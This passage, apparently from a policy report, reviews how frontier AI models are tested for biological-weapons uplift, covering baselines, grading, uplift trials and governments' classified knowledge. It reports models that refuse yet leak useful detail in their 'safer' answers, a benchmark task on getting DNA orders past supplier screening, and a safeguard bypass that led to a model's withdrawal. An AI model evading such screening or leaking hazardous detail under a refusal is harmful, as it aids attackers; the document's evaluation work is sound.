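OpenAI used more people for TroubleshootingBench, where 12 specialists with PhDs each answered one question from each of 52 protocols. OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores. Twelve is a decent sample for this field, but it is small enough that the threshold could be far off.

The threshold is an estimate of the score that 80% of all comparable specialists would fall below. Call that unknown score T, and treat the 12 people as a random sample. Each then has an 80% chance of scoring below T. The number who do, X, follows a binomial distribution, the same one that gives the number of heads in 12 tosses of a coin weighted to land heads 80% of the time:

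P(X = k) = C(12, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(12−k)

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 12. If at least seven people score below T, the seventh-lowest score is below T. If no more than 11 do, the highest score is above T. The range from the seventh-lowest score to the highest therefore contains T whenever X is between 7 and 11.

| Number scoring below T | Probability |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 1.9% |
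| 7 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 13.3% |
| 9 | 23.6% |
| 10 | 28.3% |
| 11 | 20.6% |
| All 12 | 6.9% |

The five middle rows add up to about 91%. Statisticians call such a range distribution-free, because the calculation doesn't assume the scores follow a bell curve or any other shape.

In an invented example, the seventh-lowest score is 33%, the tenth-lowest is 44% and the highest is 56%. OpenAI's threshold would be about 44%, but the true 80th percentile of all specialists could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 56%. A model that scored 50% would therefore pass the threshold but might still be worse than a fifth of specialists, while one that scored 38% would fall below it but might be better than four-fifths of them.

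Even the full range from the lowest score to the highest contains T only 93% of the time, so 12 people are too few for the 95% interval that scientists usually want. Fourteen would be just enough. With 50 people, a 95% interval would run from the 35th-lowest score to the 46th-lowest, which is usually a much narrower range.

The small number of questions adds more uncertainty, because a person who would get 40% right on an endless supply of similar questions will often score seven percentage points higher or lower on a set of 52. The specialists were also people with a PhD in one of several biological fields who agreed to take part, so they were not a random sample.

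Having few specialists in a baseline matters little when the gap between their scores and the model's is large. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, fell far short of specialists at finding errors in protocols, and testing a few more specialists would probably not have changed that. A small baseline does the most harm when a model comes close to the threshold, which is also when a company most needs a reliable answer.

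### Running the model and grading its answers

Engineers do most of the work of running the test, but they need a version of the model that will answer the questions. Wallace and colleagues reported that OpenAI's released models scored about 0% on the long-form questions because they refused to answer. That score measures how well the safeguards work on straightforward requests, not what the models know, so testers ask companies for versions with fewer safeguards.

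SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, with the filters for biological content turned off, and asked it each VCT question at least ten times. Refusals still made comparison with other models difficult. In another SecureBio test, on human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions and outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. But the few questions a model answers may be easier than the others, so a high score on them is hard to interpret.

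Three SecureBio specialists with PhDs, and 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also questioned GPT-5.5 for a total of about 22 hours. They noticed that the model sometimes declined a request and then included useful information in the safer answer it offered. It also misread a published paper and defended its mistake until a specialist pointed it out. Software that only marks final answers would probably have missed both problems.

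Software usually grades question sets, but Ackerman and colleagues used human graders in the third biothreat paper. They ran their 1,010 prompts on one model and gave the answers to 15 specialists in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations. Each specialist rated about 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and how likely a user would be to accept them. Three graders tried new software that skipped some answers, and all three eventually went back to the older tool.

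Graders disagree, and the way evaluators combine their scores can hide an important warning. Ackerman and colleagues took the median score for each answer and discarded any score that differed from it by more than a quarter of the scale, or 2.5 points on the ten-point danger scale. If two graders give an answer a 2 and a third gives it an 8 because only she recognises a hazard, this procedure discards her score. They found that this step changed overall medians by less than 2%, but an overall median is unlikely to reveal a rare and serious hazard. As an alternative, they mentioned the Delphi method, in which specialists see one another's views and revise their own over several rounds. It takes longer, but it would let the third grader explain her score to the others.

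The pilot also shows how much a verdict can depend on the scoring rule. At the lower of two thresholds, 88% of the answers counted as accurate, but only 10% counted as accurate, complete and dangerous. The paper combined several such measures into an overall grade of B+ for the model. One measure counted answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete, and 47.6% of all answers met it. But in the paper's breakdown by category, the figure for the same measure is between 76% and 94% in all nine categories. An overall percentage can't be lower than the percentage in every category, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or follow a different rule. The paper grades the overall figure C and the category figures F.

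### Designing and grading an uplift trial

An uplift trial also needs volunteers to play the attackers. People who know about real attackers write the scenario. A statistician decides how many volunteers to recruit and how to divide them, since the groups may otherwise be too small to show whether the model helped. Biology and security specialists then grade the volunteers' work. Without the security specialists, a plan that would quickly attract the police can get high marks.

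In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps in acquiring a weapon. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, which implies a score of about 63% for the Claude group. The uplift was well below Anthropic's fivefold threshold, but the company still switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

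An earlier RAND study, using models from the summer of 2023, found no significant difference. It had only 15 teams (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*), so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Better models probably explain part of the change between the two studies, but the studies also used different graders and marking schemes, so it is hard to say how much.

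Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tried to make such trials easier to compare by fixing the rules in advance. Volunteers for the biology part needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have a life sciences degree. One panel of specialists graded the technical side of each plan, and another graded the operational side, including the chance that the authorities would step in. The graders did not know which volunteers had used the model. This matters because a grader who expects AI to help may find the AI-assisted plans more convincing.

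The trial measured how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. For the first, it compared people who used the model from the start to people who wrote a plan without it. For the second, some volunteers wrote a plan without the model on the first day and improved it with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with the model sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert's, but they could confirm a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

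The second comparison has a weakness: nobody revised a plan without the model's help, because the volunteers who never used it worked for only one day. Most people can improve a first draft after a night's sleep, and the trial cannot separate that improvement from the model's contribution. Inviting half of the internet-only group back for a second day would have solved the problem at modest cost.

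In 2026, companies also relied on long tasks that a model carries out alone. *SecureBio*, an outside profile of the organisation of that name, lists the organisation's contributions to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report published with a new model). They included tasks, developed with the firms Deloitte and Signature Science, that test whether a model can design a complex virology process from beginning to end. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio ran three sets of multi-step tasks and four question sets, and its own scientists also questioned the model. Once specialists have written a task and its marking criteria, evaluators can run it again on every new model at little cost. But these tests involve no beginners, so they cannot show how much of the model's ability a beginner could use. Companies still need trials with people to measure that, such as the larger laboratory trial that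 Anthropic helped to sponsor, whose results came out in 2026.

### Reaching a verdict

Finally, someone has to decide what the results mean for a model's capability level. OpenAI calls its 80th-percentile score an "indicator threshold", and Wallace and colleagues wrote that the final decision also considers threat models and safeguards. For gpt-oss, they relied heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High level. Even a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible did worse than o3 on nearly all the biology tests. Such a comparison avoids the problem of thin human baselines, but if the specialists were wrong about o3, the mistake carries over to every model compared with it.

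An expert-level score is weak evidence of uplift. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) noted that GPT-4 had answered 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly, roughly matching or exceeding the two-person baseline. Yet the studies it cited found that a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone.

AI Frontiers made the opposite complaint, that companies were beginning to set their thresholds so high that a real virologist skilled enough to do serious harm would not count as a concern. OpenAI's pooled baseline of 80% fits that description, since a specialist who outscored four-fifths of the others still fell 17 points short of it.

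Both objections are sound, because a test score is not the same as the ability to cause harm. A virologist who scores 22% on VCT can still run a laboratory, and a model that scores 54% can't do lab work itself but can advise a great many people who can. For a threshold about helping novices, one ordinary specialist's score is a better warning line than the pooled answers of a group, since most novices couldn't get good advice from even one specialist. A model that crosses that line should go through an uplift trial before anyone concludes that it is dangerous.

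## What happens when models outscore the specialists

A test that specialists write and check works only while they have more expertise than the models taking it. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated", meaning that the best models already score near the top. GPT-5.5 has since outscored every specialist who took the Virology Capabilities Test.

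The first problem is that the answer key may be wrong. Suppose specialists write 100 questions and get the official answer wrong on ten of them. A model that answers all 100 correctly scores 90. A weaker model that makes the same ten mistakes as the specialists and gets 85 of the other 90 right scores 95 and ranks first. Adding reviewers won't correct the key if they make the same mistakes.

Seth Donoughe, who stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group in July 2026, argued in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. If so, wrong answer keys may be fairly common. A few wrong keys hardly mattered while models scored far below specialists, but they can determine the ranking when scores are near the top of the scale.

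### Harder questions and longer tasks

SecureBio responded in part by looking for questions that hardly any specialist can answer. World Class Biology has 96 of these questions. Each needs a written answer, which SecureBio marks against a list of points it must and must not contain. The answers often depend on unpublished insights. Donoughe and Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, wrote that experts score under 15%. An early version of GPT-5.5 scored 53%, according to SecureBio, and three other OpenAI models did slightly better on the questions they didn't refuse.

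The person who wrote each question knew the answer, but the expert score is low partly because specialists answered questions outside their own areas of biology. This matters for Anthropic's CB-2 level, which depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist in that specialist's own field. GPT-5.5 outscored every human participant except one, who answered only two questions, both within their expertise. Assessing CB-2 requires comparing models with specialists in their own fields, as in that case, but two questions are far too few to draw conclusions from.

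ABC-Bench tests models on three computer tasks rather than questions: designing pieces of DNA that join into a longer one, getting such pieces past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Software grades the finished work against fixed criteria. For comparison, SecureBio paid biologists $200 a task, or $40 an hour for anyone who used the full five hours. They had a PhD or similar industry experience and at least two years of programming. Groups of 12, 13 and 9 biologists averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks, respectively, and Mueller put the overall average at 24%. Every model tested beat the median biologist on the tasks it agreed to do.

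That result probably exaggerates the models' lead. *ABC-Bench* acknowledges that the format may have put the biologists at a disadvantage, because specialists normally design DNA with existing software rather than writing their own. Several people lost marks for coding errors. Letting them use their usual tools would give a fairer baseline.

SecureBio also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the manufacturer's instructions and photographs of the robot, ran the code the model wrote, and passed back any error messages. The DNA came together correctly in all three attempts. That is a small sample, since a method that works only half the time would succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight. The attempts also used a routine technique and a commercial kit. Still, they show that success in the software version can carry over to a real laboratory.

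*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* introduced a third test, which measures whether a general AI model can operate specialised biological models such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. The test's nine tasks follow a protein design project that could have peaceful or hostile uses. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported that models used the tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over many steps. SecureBio has specialist scores for only three of the nine tasks. It keeps ABLE for independent assessments instead of licensing it to companies, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test.

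Mueller also said in July 2026 that VCT-2, a successor to the Virology Capabilities Test, was "soon to be released". There is no sign yet that SecureBio has released it.

### Scoring predictions instead of answers

These tests still need someone who knows what a correct answer looks like. Evaluators can avoid that need by asking for predictions. A laboratory runs a harmless experiment and keeps the result private, the model and some specialists each predict the result, and the evaluators compare the predictions with it. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* discussed such tests as "predictive biology", and *SciPredict* (2026) examines whether language models can predict the outcomes of experiments across the natural sciences. SecureBio is putting a good deal of effort into the approach, and Donoughe called the early results promising.

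Forecasters usually give probabilities, which evaluators can grade with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't. If a specialist gives a 60% chance to a result that occurs, the penalty is 0.4², or 0.16. A model that gave it 80% gets a penalty of 0.04. Because forecasts are scored against the experiment's result, a model's score can keep improving long after it has passed the best specialist's.

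However, the method takes a lot of laboratory time. Suppose a model predicts 70% of results correctly and specialists predict 60%. After 100 experiments, chance would typically shift that ten-point gap by nearly seven points (its standard error), so the gap could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to five points would take about 180 experiments. Evaluators also need to compare both scores with a crude rule, because if 70% of the experiments fail, always predicting failure will be right 70% of the time.

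Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a related test that uses real biological datasets. It reports that Anthropic's latest models solved many problems that a panel of human experts could not, sometimes with very different strategies. Anthropic could tell those solutions were correct only because the correct answers did not come from the panel.

Prediction is a poor test of judgement and new ideas. As Donoughe pointed out, the value of a theory or research direction may not become clear for years, and this is true of much of the most consequential science. It is also true of the work described in the companies' upper levels. Finding out whether a model's idea for a novel weapon would succeed would require building the weapon, which no evaluator can do.

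As a partial substitute, the specialists who questioned GPT-5.5 for SecureBio described a set of samples and a research aim and asked the model to plan the experiments. Its plan largely matched a real follow-up study that was still unpublished. That is impressive, but the comparison rewards a model for matching the scientists' choices, so a plan for a better study would have looked like a failure.

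### How much skill can be written down

High scores matter less if the hardest parts of biology can't be put into words. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasted biology with hacking, where a model can find and exploit a weakness entirely on a computer. A biological attack also takes materials, equipment and laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expected the danger to grow gradually, with no single clear threshold.

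Donoughe thinks scientists exaggerate how much of their knowledge can't be written down. From SecureBio's work with specialists, he concluded that they overestimate their own abilities and how hard it is to put what they know into a usable form. He still called it an open question how much of that knowledge is truly tacit. He gave no figures, so his claim is hard to weigh against the history of weapons programmes that lacked practical skill.

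The best direct evidence comes from a large laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. Staff taught them laboratory safety but no techniques, and left them to work out which materials they needed.

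Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy in a dish, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

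Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the result is compatible with AI help slightly lowering the chance of success, not changing it, or more than doubling it.

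The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

The low completion rates are only partial evidence that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Cell culture was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The AI group had more trouble with a task that required the right DNA sequences and reagents, where the models often gave wrong answers. Those were errors in written knowledge, which later models may not make. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners learn some skills better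 by watching than by reading.

Donoughe and the trial could both be right, because he asked whether specialists' knowledge can be written down, while Hong and colleagues tested whether beginners could use what a model wrote. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as an internet-only group on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, but still did worse than the models alone. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the models, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

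The trial also tested specialists' judgement. Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Their forecast for the AI group was about five times the actual rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. A good experiment can apparently settle some disagreements that discussion alone would not.

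### Newer models and newer trials

All the models in the trial date from mid-2025, and current ones score much higher on written tests. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026. One of the trial's organisers wrote that four new leading models came out while the volunteers were still working (METR, 2026). The trial took four people more than a year to set up and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, but the organiser thought skilled staff were harder to find than money. He suggested running such trials about twice a year, independently of individual model releases, to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do.

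The newer trials test planning instead of laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues assigned 139 of their 527 novices to biology. They found no material uplift in that group, although specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of the AI-assisted plans.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a virus, using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because everyone relied solely on an AI model, with no internet-only group for comparison. It could at most show whether one model helped more than the other. Reflection also acknowledged that the sample was small and had a significant outlier. The company has begun laboratory trials for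 more capable models.

### Testing help to experts

A trial with novices needs many volunteers but few specialists. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 volunteers, but needed only 12 technical experts for the whole biology part. The volunteers produced 184 biology plans, and at least two experts read each one, or about 31 plans per expert.

In CB-2, by contrast, the people the model might help are trained scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Specialists in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed and breadth than new basic skills, so a trial with them has to measure time saved as well as success. An early OpenAI study of GPT-4, with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, is partly consistent with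 this. The biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but the overall effect was not statistically significant.

METR warned that expert trials will be much harder to run. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, novel research has no agreed measure of success, and the work needs closer supervision because the results could be dangerous.

Trials of teams would soon require an unrealistic number of people. If a trial had as many five-person teams as the Boston trial had individuals, about 75 in each of two groups, it would need 750 trained scientists. To test whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist, evaluators would also want some teams that work with such a specialist. Twenty of these teams would need twenty specialists from a pool that may number only in the hundreds, and evaluators would need other specialists to judge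 the results.

A more practical design would give every team two harmless research problems, one to solve with the model and one without, in random order. Each team would serve as its own comparison, which would at least halve the number of teams needed. A few specialists could also attempt the same problems alone, to show how much of a specialist's contribution the model supplied. The trial would be too small to detect modest effects, but CB-2 concerns a large effect.

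In practice, companies have relied on smaller studies and expert opinion. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran planning trials with PhD-level biologists. In one trial, the biologists earned 64% of the available marks with AI help and 37% with only the internet, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic's later CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts.

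OpenAI's outside evidence on GPT-5.5 also included specialists' judgements. The three specialists who questioned the model for SecureBio thought that it probably gave novices limited help, because it tended to withhold practical detail, but that it might help experienced people plan research. They had no control group, and the model refused so often in two of the reviewers' fields that they could not find the limits of its knowledge. Their view is a useful warning that the model might help experts, but it can't show how much more an expert would achieve with it.

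Forecasters badly misjudged the Boston trial, so companies should check their advisers' judgement before relying on it. They could ask each adviser to predict the results of coming trials and give more weight to those who predict well. This would cost almost nothing, although it would take several trials to tell good judgement from luck.

### Letting models write and grade

Since models now outscore most specialists on written tests, they could take over some of the specialists' work, most obviously grading. Gupta and colleagues suggested that AI systems could score plans and human experts could then check the scores, but they did not try it. They warned that evaluators would need to compare the results carefully with fully human grading to avoid systematic bias. For tasks with a definite output, such as those in ABC-Bench, ordinary software can do the grading without any AI judgement.

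Measuring an AI grader's average agreement with human graders is not a sufficient check, because the rare dangerous answers matter most. Suppose the AI grader clears 1,000 answers as harmless, and specialists check 100 of them at random and find no mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 28 of the 1,000 could still be dangerous. To be equally confident that no more than two were dangerous, the specialists would have to check more than 600. Automation would save them a lot of routine marking but much less of the search for rare hazards.

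Evaluators can make that search more efficient by planting answers that specialists know are dangerous and counting how many the AI grader catches. Some of these answers should begin with a refusal. In one ABLE task, GPT-5.5 began every attempt by declining but still scored points for what followed, so a grader that processed only the refusal would have missed the useful part.

Writing questions is riskier to automate. A model can produce hundreds of variations on a specialist's question, but it will tend to draw on what it learned in training. The resulting test could leave out the unpublished knowledge that separates a rare specialist from a well-read one. If the same model, or a closely related one, takes the test, its score will probably be too high. Using a model from a different developer would reduce this problem, though models trained on much of the same text may share gaps.

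A specialist should also answer a sample of the machine-written questions before seeing the official answers. When the specialist's answer differs from the model's, a second specialist should review the evidence for both, without favoring either by default. If the question is important and harmless enough, a laboratory can run the experiment.

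## Why governments alone hold part of the knowledge

A company can hire virologists to test a model on laboratory methods, but nobody it hires will be free to say what a hostile state is working on or which pathogens a country's detectors miss. Governments keep such information to themselves for several reasons, only some of which mean that governments must also run the tests.

### Intelligence on possible attackers

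The strongest reason is that governments collect intelligence on people who might attack. Anyone can write a plausible threat model from published history, but an agency that intercepts messages and runs informants may know what a particular group has tried to buy and whom it has tried to recruit. AISI wrote that detailed work on threat models often needs "highly sensitive information" about paths to harm and the people who might follow them.

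The type of attacker changes what a test result means. RAND (2026) proposed a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks that varies with the attacker's resources. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, but a state or a well-funded group is harder to block and may respond more to the risk of getting caught. A model that explains basic techniques clearly would help the individual a good deal but would hardly help a state that already employs microbiologists.

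CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* noted that some government intelligence is too sensitive to share with companies because it could reveal sources or methods. Suppose an agency learns from an informant that a group is stuck on one step of its plan. If the agency tells an AI company to test that step, and the group hears about it, its leaders may identify the informant.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) complained that no standing classified channel connects the US government with AI companies. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction. She described a dispute in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 18 days over a way around their safeguards that the company considered narrow. The two sides had no shared facts and improvised the rules. The dispute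 arose from concern about cyberattacks, and information sharing is better developed for cyberattacks than for biology.

Companies and governments each lack information that the other has. Hersman and Nelson pointed out that governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and their records of suspicious users. A company may see an account asking odd questions without knowing that the police are watching its owner, while the police don't know about the questions.

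Secret intelligence on biological weapons has also been badly wrong. Western governments underestimated the Soviet programme until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 2003 the United States made the opposite mistake, claiming that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but inspectors found none after the invasion. Both mistakes are easy to make because biological weapons work can look like civilian work. An evaluator with a clearance gets the best information available, but it may still be unreliable.

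### Old weapons programmes and present biodefence

Governments also hold the records of their own former weapons programmes. Britain gave up its offensive biological work in the 1950s, and President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. The files that remain closed may describe attempts and failures that no historian has written about. But someone who joined the American programme at 25 in its last year would turn 82 in 2026, so the government can consult almost none of the people who worked on it. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about tacit knowledge, those people were more valuable than the files.

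*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) raises a different doubt about such records. The three work at or with Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, and argue that American officials could once judge what rivals might achieve by what their own scientists could do. AI systems may find routes that no human team has considered, which would make that comparison less reliable. Old records are therefore a rather weak reason to leave testing to governments, especially since historians have already published much of what earlier programmes learned.

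Governments also hold more current knowledge from biodefence research. Their laboratories study dangerous pathogens to develop detectors, vaccines and treatments, and they sometimes discover that one of these does not work. Publishing such a result could help other countries fix the problem, but it could also show an attacker which weakness to exploit. An evaluator who knows about the weakness can check whether a model leads people towards it. Without that knowledge, the evaluator may mark such an answer as harmless speculation.

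Laboratories that can safely handle the most dangerous pathogens are scarce too. Officials in the United States and Britain control who may work with these organisms, but the laboratories are not secret, and several American universities have one. Most evaluations don't need these laboratories because volunteers and models work on harmless substitutes. If someone questions whether a substitute demands the same skill as the pathogen, a scientist who has handled both can say, but for the most dangerous pathogens such scientists work in only a few laboratories.

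### Tests that look like weapons work

Whether work breaks the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its purpose, and the Convention has no inspectors, so other countries have to infer a government's purpose from what they can see. If a government asked a model to design a weapon and had its own scientists check the design in a secret facility, the project would look much like a weapons programme.

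President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security ordered a plan for classified biological tests of AI models. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024), the plan had to include safeguards so that nobody misconstrued the tests "as offensive capability development".

Treaty sensitivity is partly an argument for government control. A government has treaty lawyers who can review a test beforehand and diplomats who can answer questions about it. A company that went too far could break the criminal laws that implement the convention. But a state's secret test will worry its rivals more than a university's published one, so treaty sensitivity also gives governments a reason to do less of this work.

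Generous and colleagues wanted the government to do much more. They argued that nobody can predict what 100,000 AI agents (models that work through a task by themselves) might discover on a supercomputer, and that the United States has to try it to find out. Their proposal covers military technology in general. It creates no treaty problem for codebreaking or submarine detection, but in biology, other countries would fear a large secret search for new threats.

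A better guide for biology is the same paper's point that officials can often warn about a class of threats without learning how to create such a threat. Classified biological tests could follow this principle by stopping at written plans and harmless proxy tasks. Members of the convention already exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes. A government could use its declaration to disclose that it tests AI models and to describe its methods in general terms.

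### Who holds what in the United States and Britain

The knowledge is spread over many agencies, and no single one could staff a complete evaluation.

| Holder | Country | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, Defense Intelligence Agency and FBI | US | What foreign states and terrorist groups want, and how far they have got |
| Department of Homeland Security | US | Information on threats, and advice on what a test result means |
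| Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories | US | Nuclear weapons designers, some biologists, and secure places to run classified tests |
| The Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick | US | Long experience with dangerous pathogens, vaccines and treatments |
| MI5, MI6, GCHQ and Defence Intelligence | UK | Intelligence on states and groups, at home and abroad |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Porton Down | UK | Chemical and biological defence research, with high-containment laboratories |
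| UK Health Security Agency | UK | Experience of real outbreaks, with high-containment laboratories of its own |

Britain applies this knowledge to AI models through UK AISI, and the United States does so mainly through NIST's AI testing centre, known as CAISI until autumn 2026. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow for tests in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers had often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other parts of government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes.

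Specialists can't help much if they can't run the models. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the national security agencies had little ability to use the most powerful AI models for many important defence needs, mainly because they lacked computers and took too long to buy them. They had an interest in describing the gap as large, because they were proposing a large computing centre for defence science that their own laboratory would presumably help to run. But the shortage was probably real. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a plan for high-security AI computing centres and a range for testing AI in national security work.

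Governments also lose knowledge when the people who have it leave. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra said she had worked at NIST building up the federal government's capacity to evaluate AI models before moving to RAND. Former officials must keep the secrets they learned, but they can still use their judgement about what makes a good test. An outside body that employs several of them may design a better evaluation than a government office that has just lost them.

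### Secret physics and open biology

The division of labour looks very different for nuclear weapons, because American law treats nuclear information unlike any other. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the wartime bomb project's strict controls in force, as *Security Classification of Information*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recounts. The act also created a category called Restricted Data, whose definition begins with "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", according to a government history of the law on the FAS website.

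Information can be Restricted Data even if nobody has marked it as such. The government interprets the law to cover a nuclear bomb design that a physicist works out alone at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It stays secret until officials decide that it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security" (*42 U.S.C. § 2162*).

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources and interviews. It dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar material. No appeals court ruled on whether the act can bar a private writer from publishing such an article.

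Biology has no such category. Officials can generally classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, which leaves out most of what biologists do. The main rule for federally funded university research is *National Security Decision Directive 189*, which President Reagan issued in 1985, when many officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology. A study for the National Academy of Sciences had found that much technology was leaking, but that universities and open science played a minor part.

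The directive says that the results of basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that thinks security requires control has to use classification, and must consider this before it awards the grant. Biological results are therefore open by default, unlike nuclear designs, which are secret until officials release them.

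The protection doesn't cover product development in industry, and a statute can override it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive and its covering memorandum left the administration a loophole. Universities still rely on the directive. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025) cites it as the reason fundamental research should be free of "deemed export" rules, which treat telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as exporting it.

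Some people have wanted to bring biology closer to the nuclear model. The National Academies discussed proposals to vet research plans and restrict the publication of results, and warned that these would profoundly change how biology laboratories work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* describes a more recent US policy that requires researchers, institutions and agencies to assess the riskiest life science projects before those projects receive any public money. The policy may prevent some dangerous results, but it does not make existing ones secret.

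These rules largely determine who can test what. If a non-profit wrote a nuclear counterpart to the Virology Capabilities Test, any useful answer key would be Restricted Data. Testers without clearances could not confirm that a model's answer was correct, or lawfully keep it if it was. A company testing for nuclear knowledge therefore needs a government partner almost from the start, which is why Anthropic worked with a US agency on its filter for nuclear questions. SecureBio could write its virology test with civilian scientists because most knowledge in their field is public.

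The October 2024 memorandum divided the work the same way. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* says that its nuclear security arm would lead the government's testing for nuclear and radiological risks but would only coordinate on chemical and biological ones. For nuclear risks, agencies were to build a lasting ability to run classified and unclassified tests, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. For biological risks, they were to write a plan within 210 days, and the Department of Energy was to start a pilot within 270.

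The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced that memorandum in June 2026, and its public text doesn't mention biological evaluations. A classified annex was due within 90 days, and it may or may not cover them. Companies and foreign governments therefore have no public account of what the American government now plans to test in secret.

### How much testing needs a clearance

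Hersman and Nelson argued that companies and their advisers can't solve the problem alone because they lack the classified intelligence needed to understand who poses a threat.

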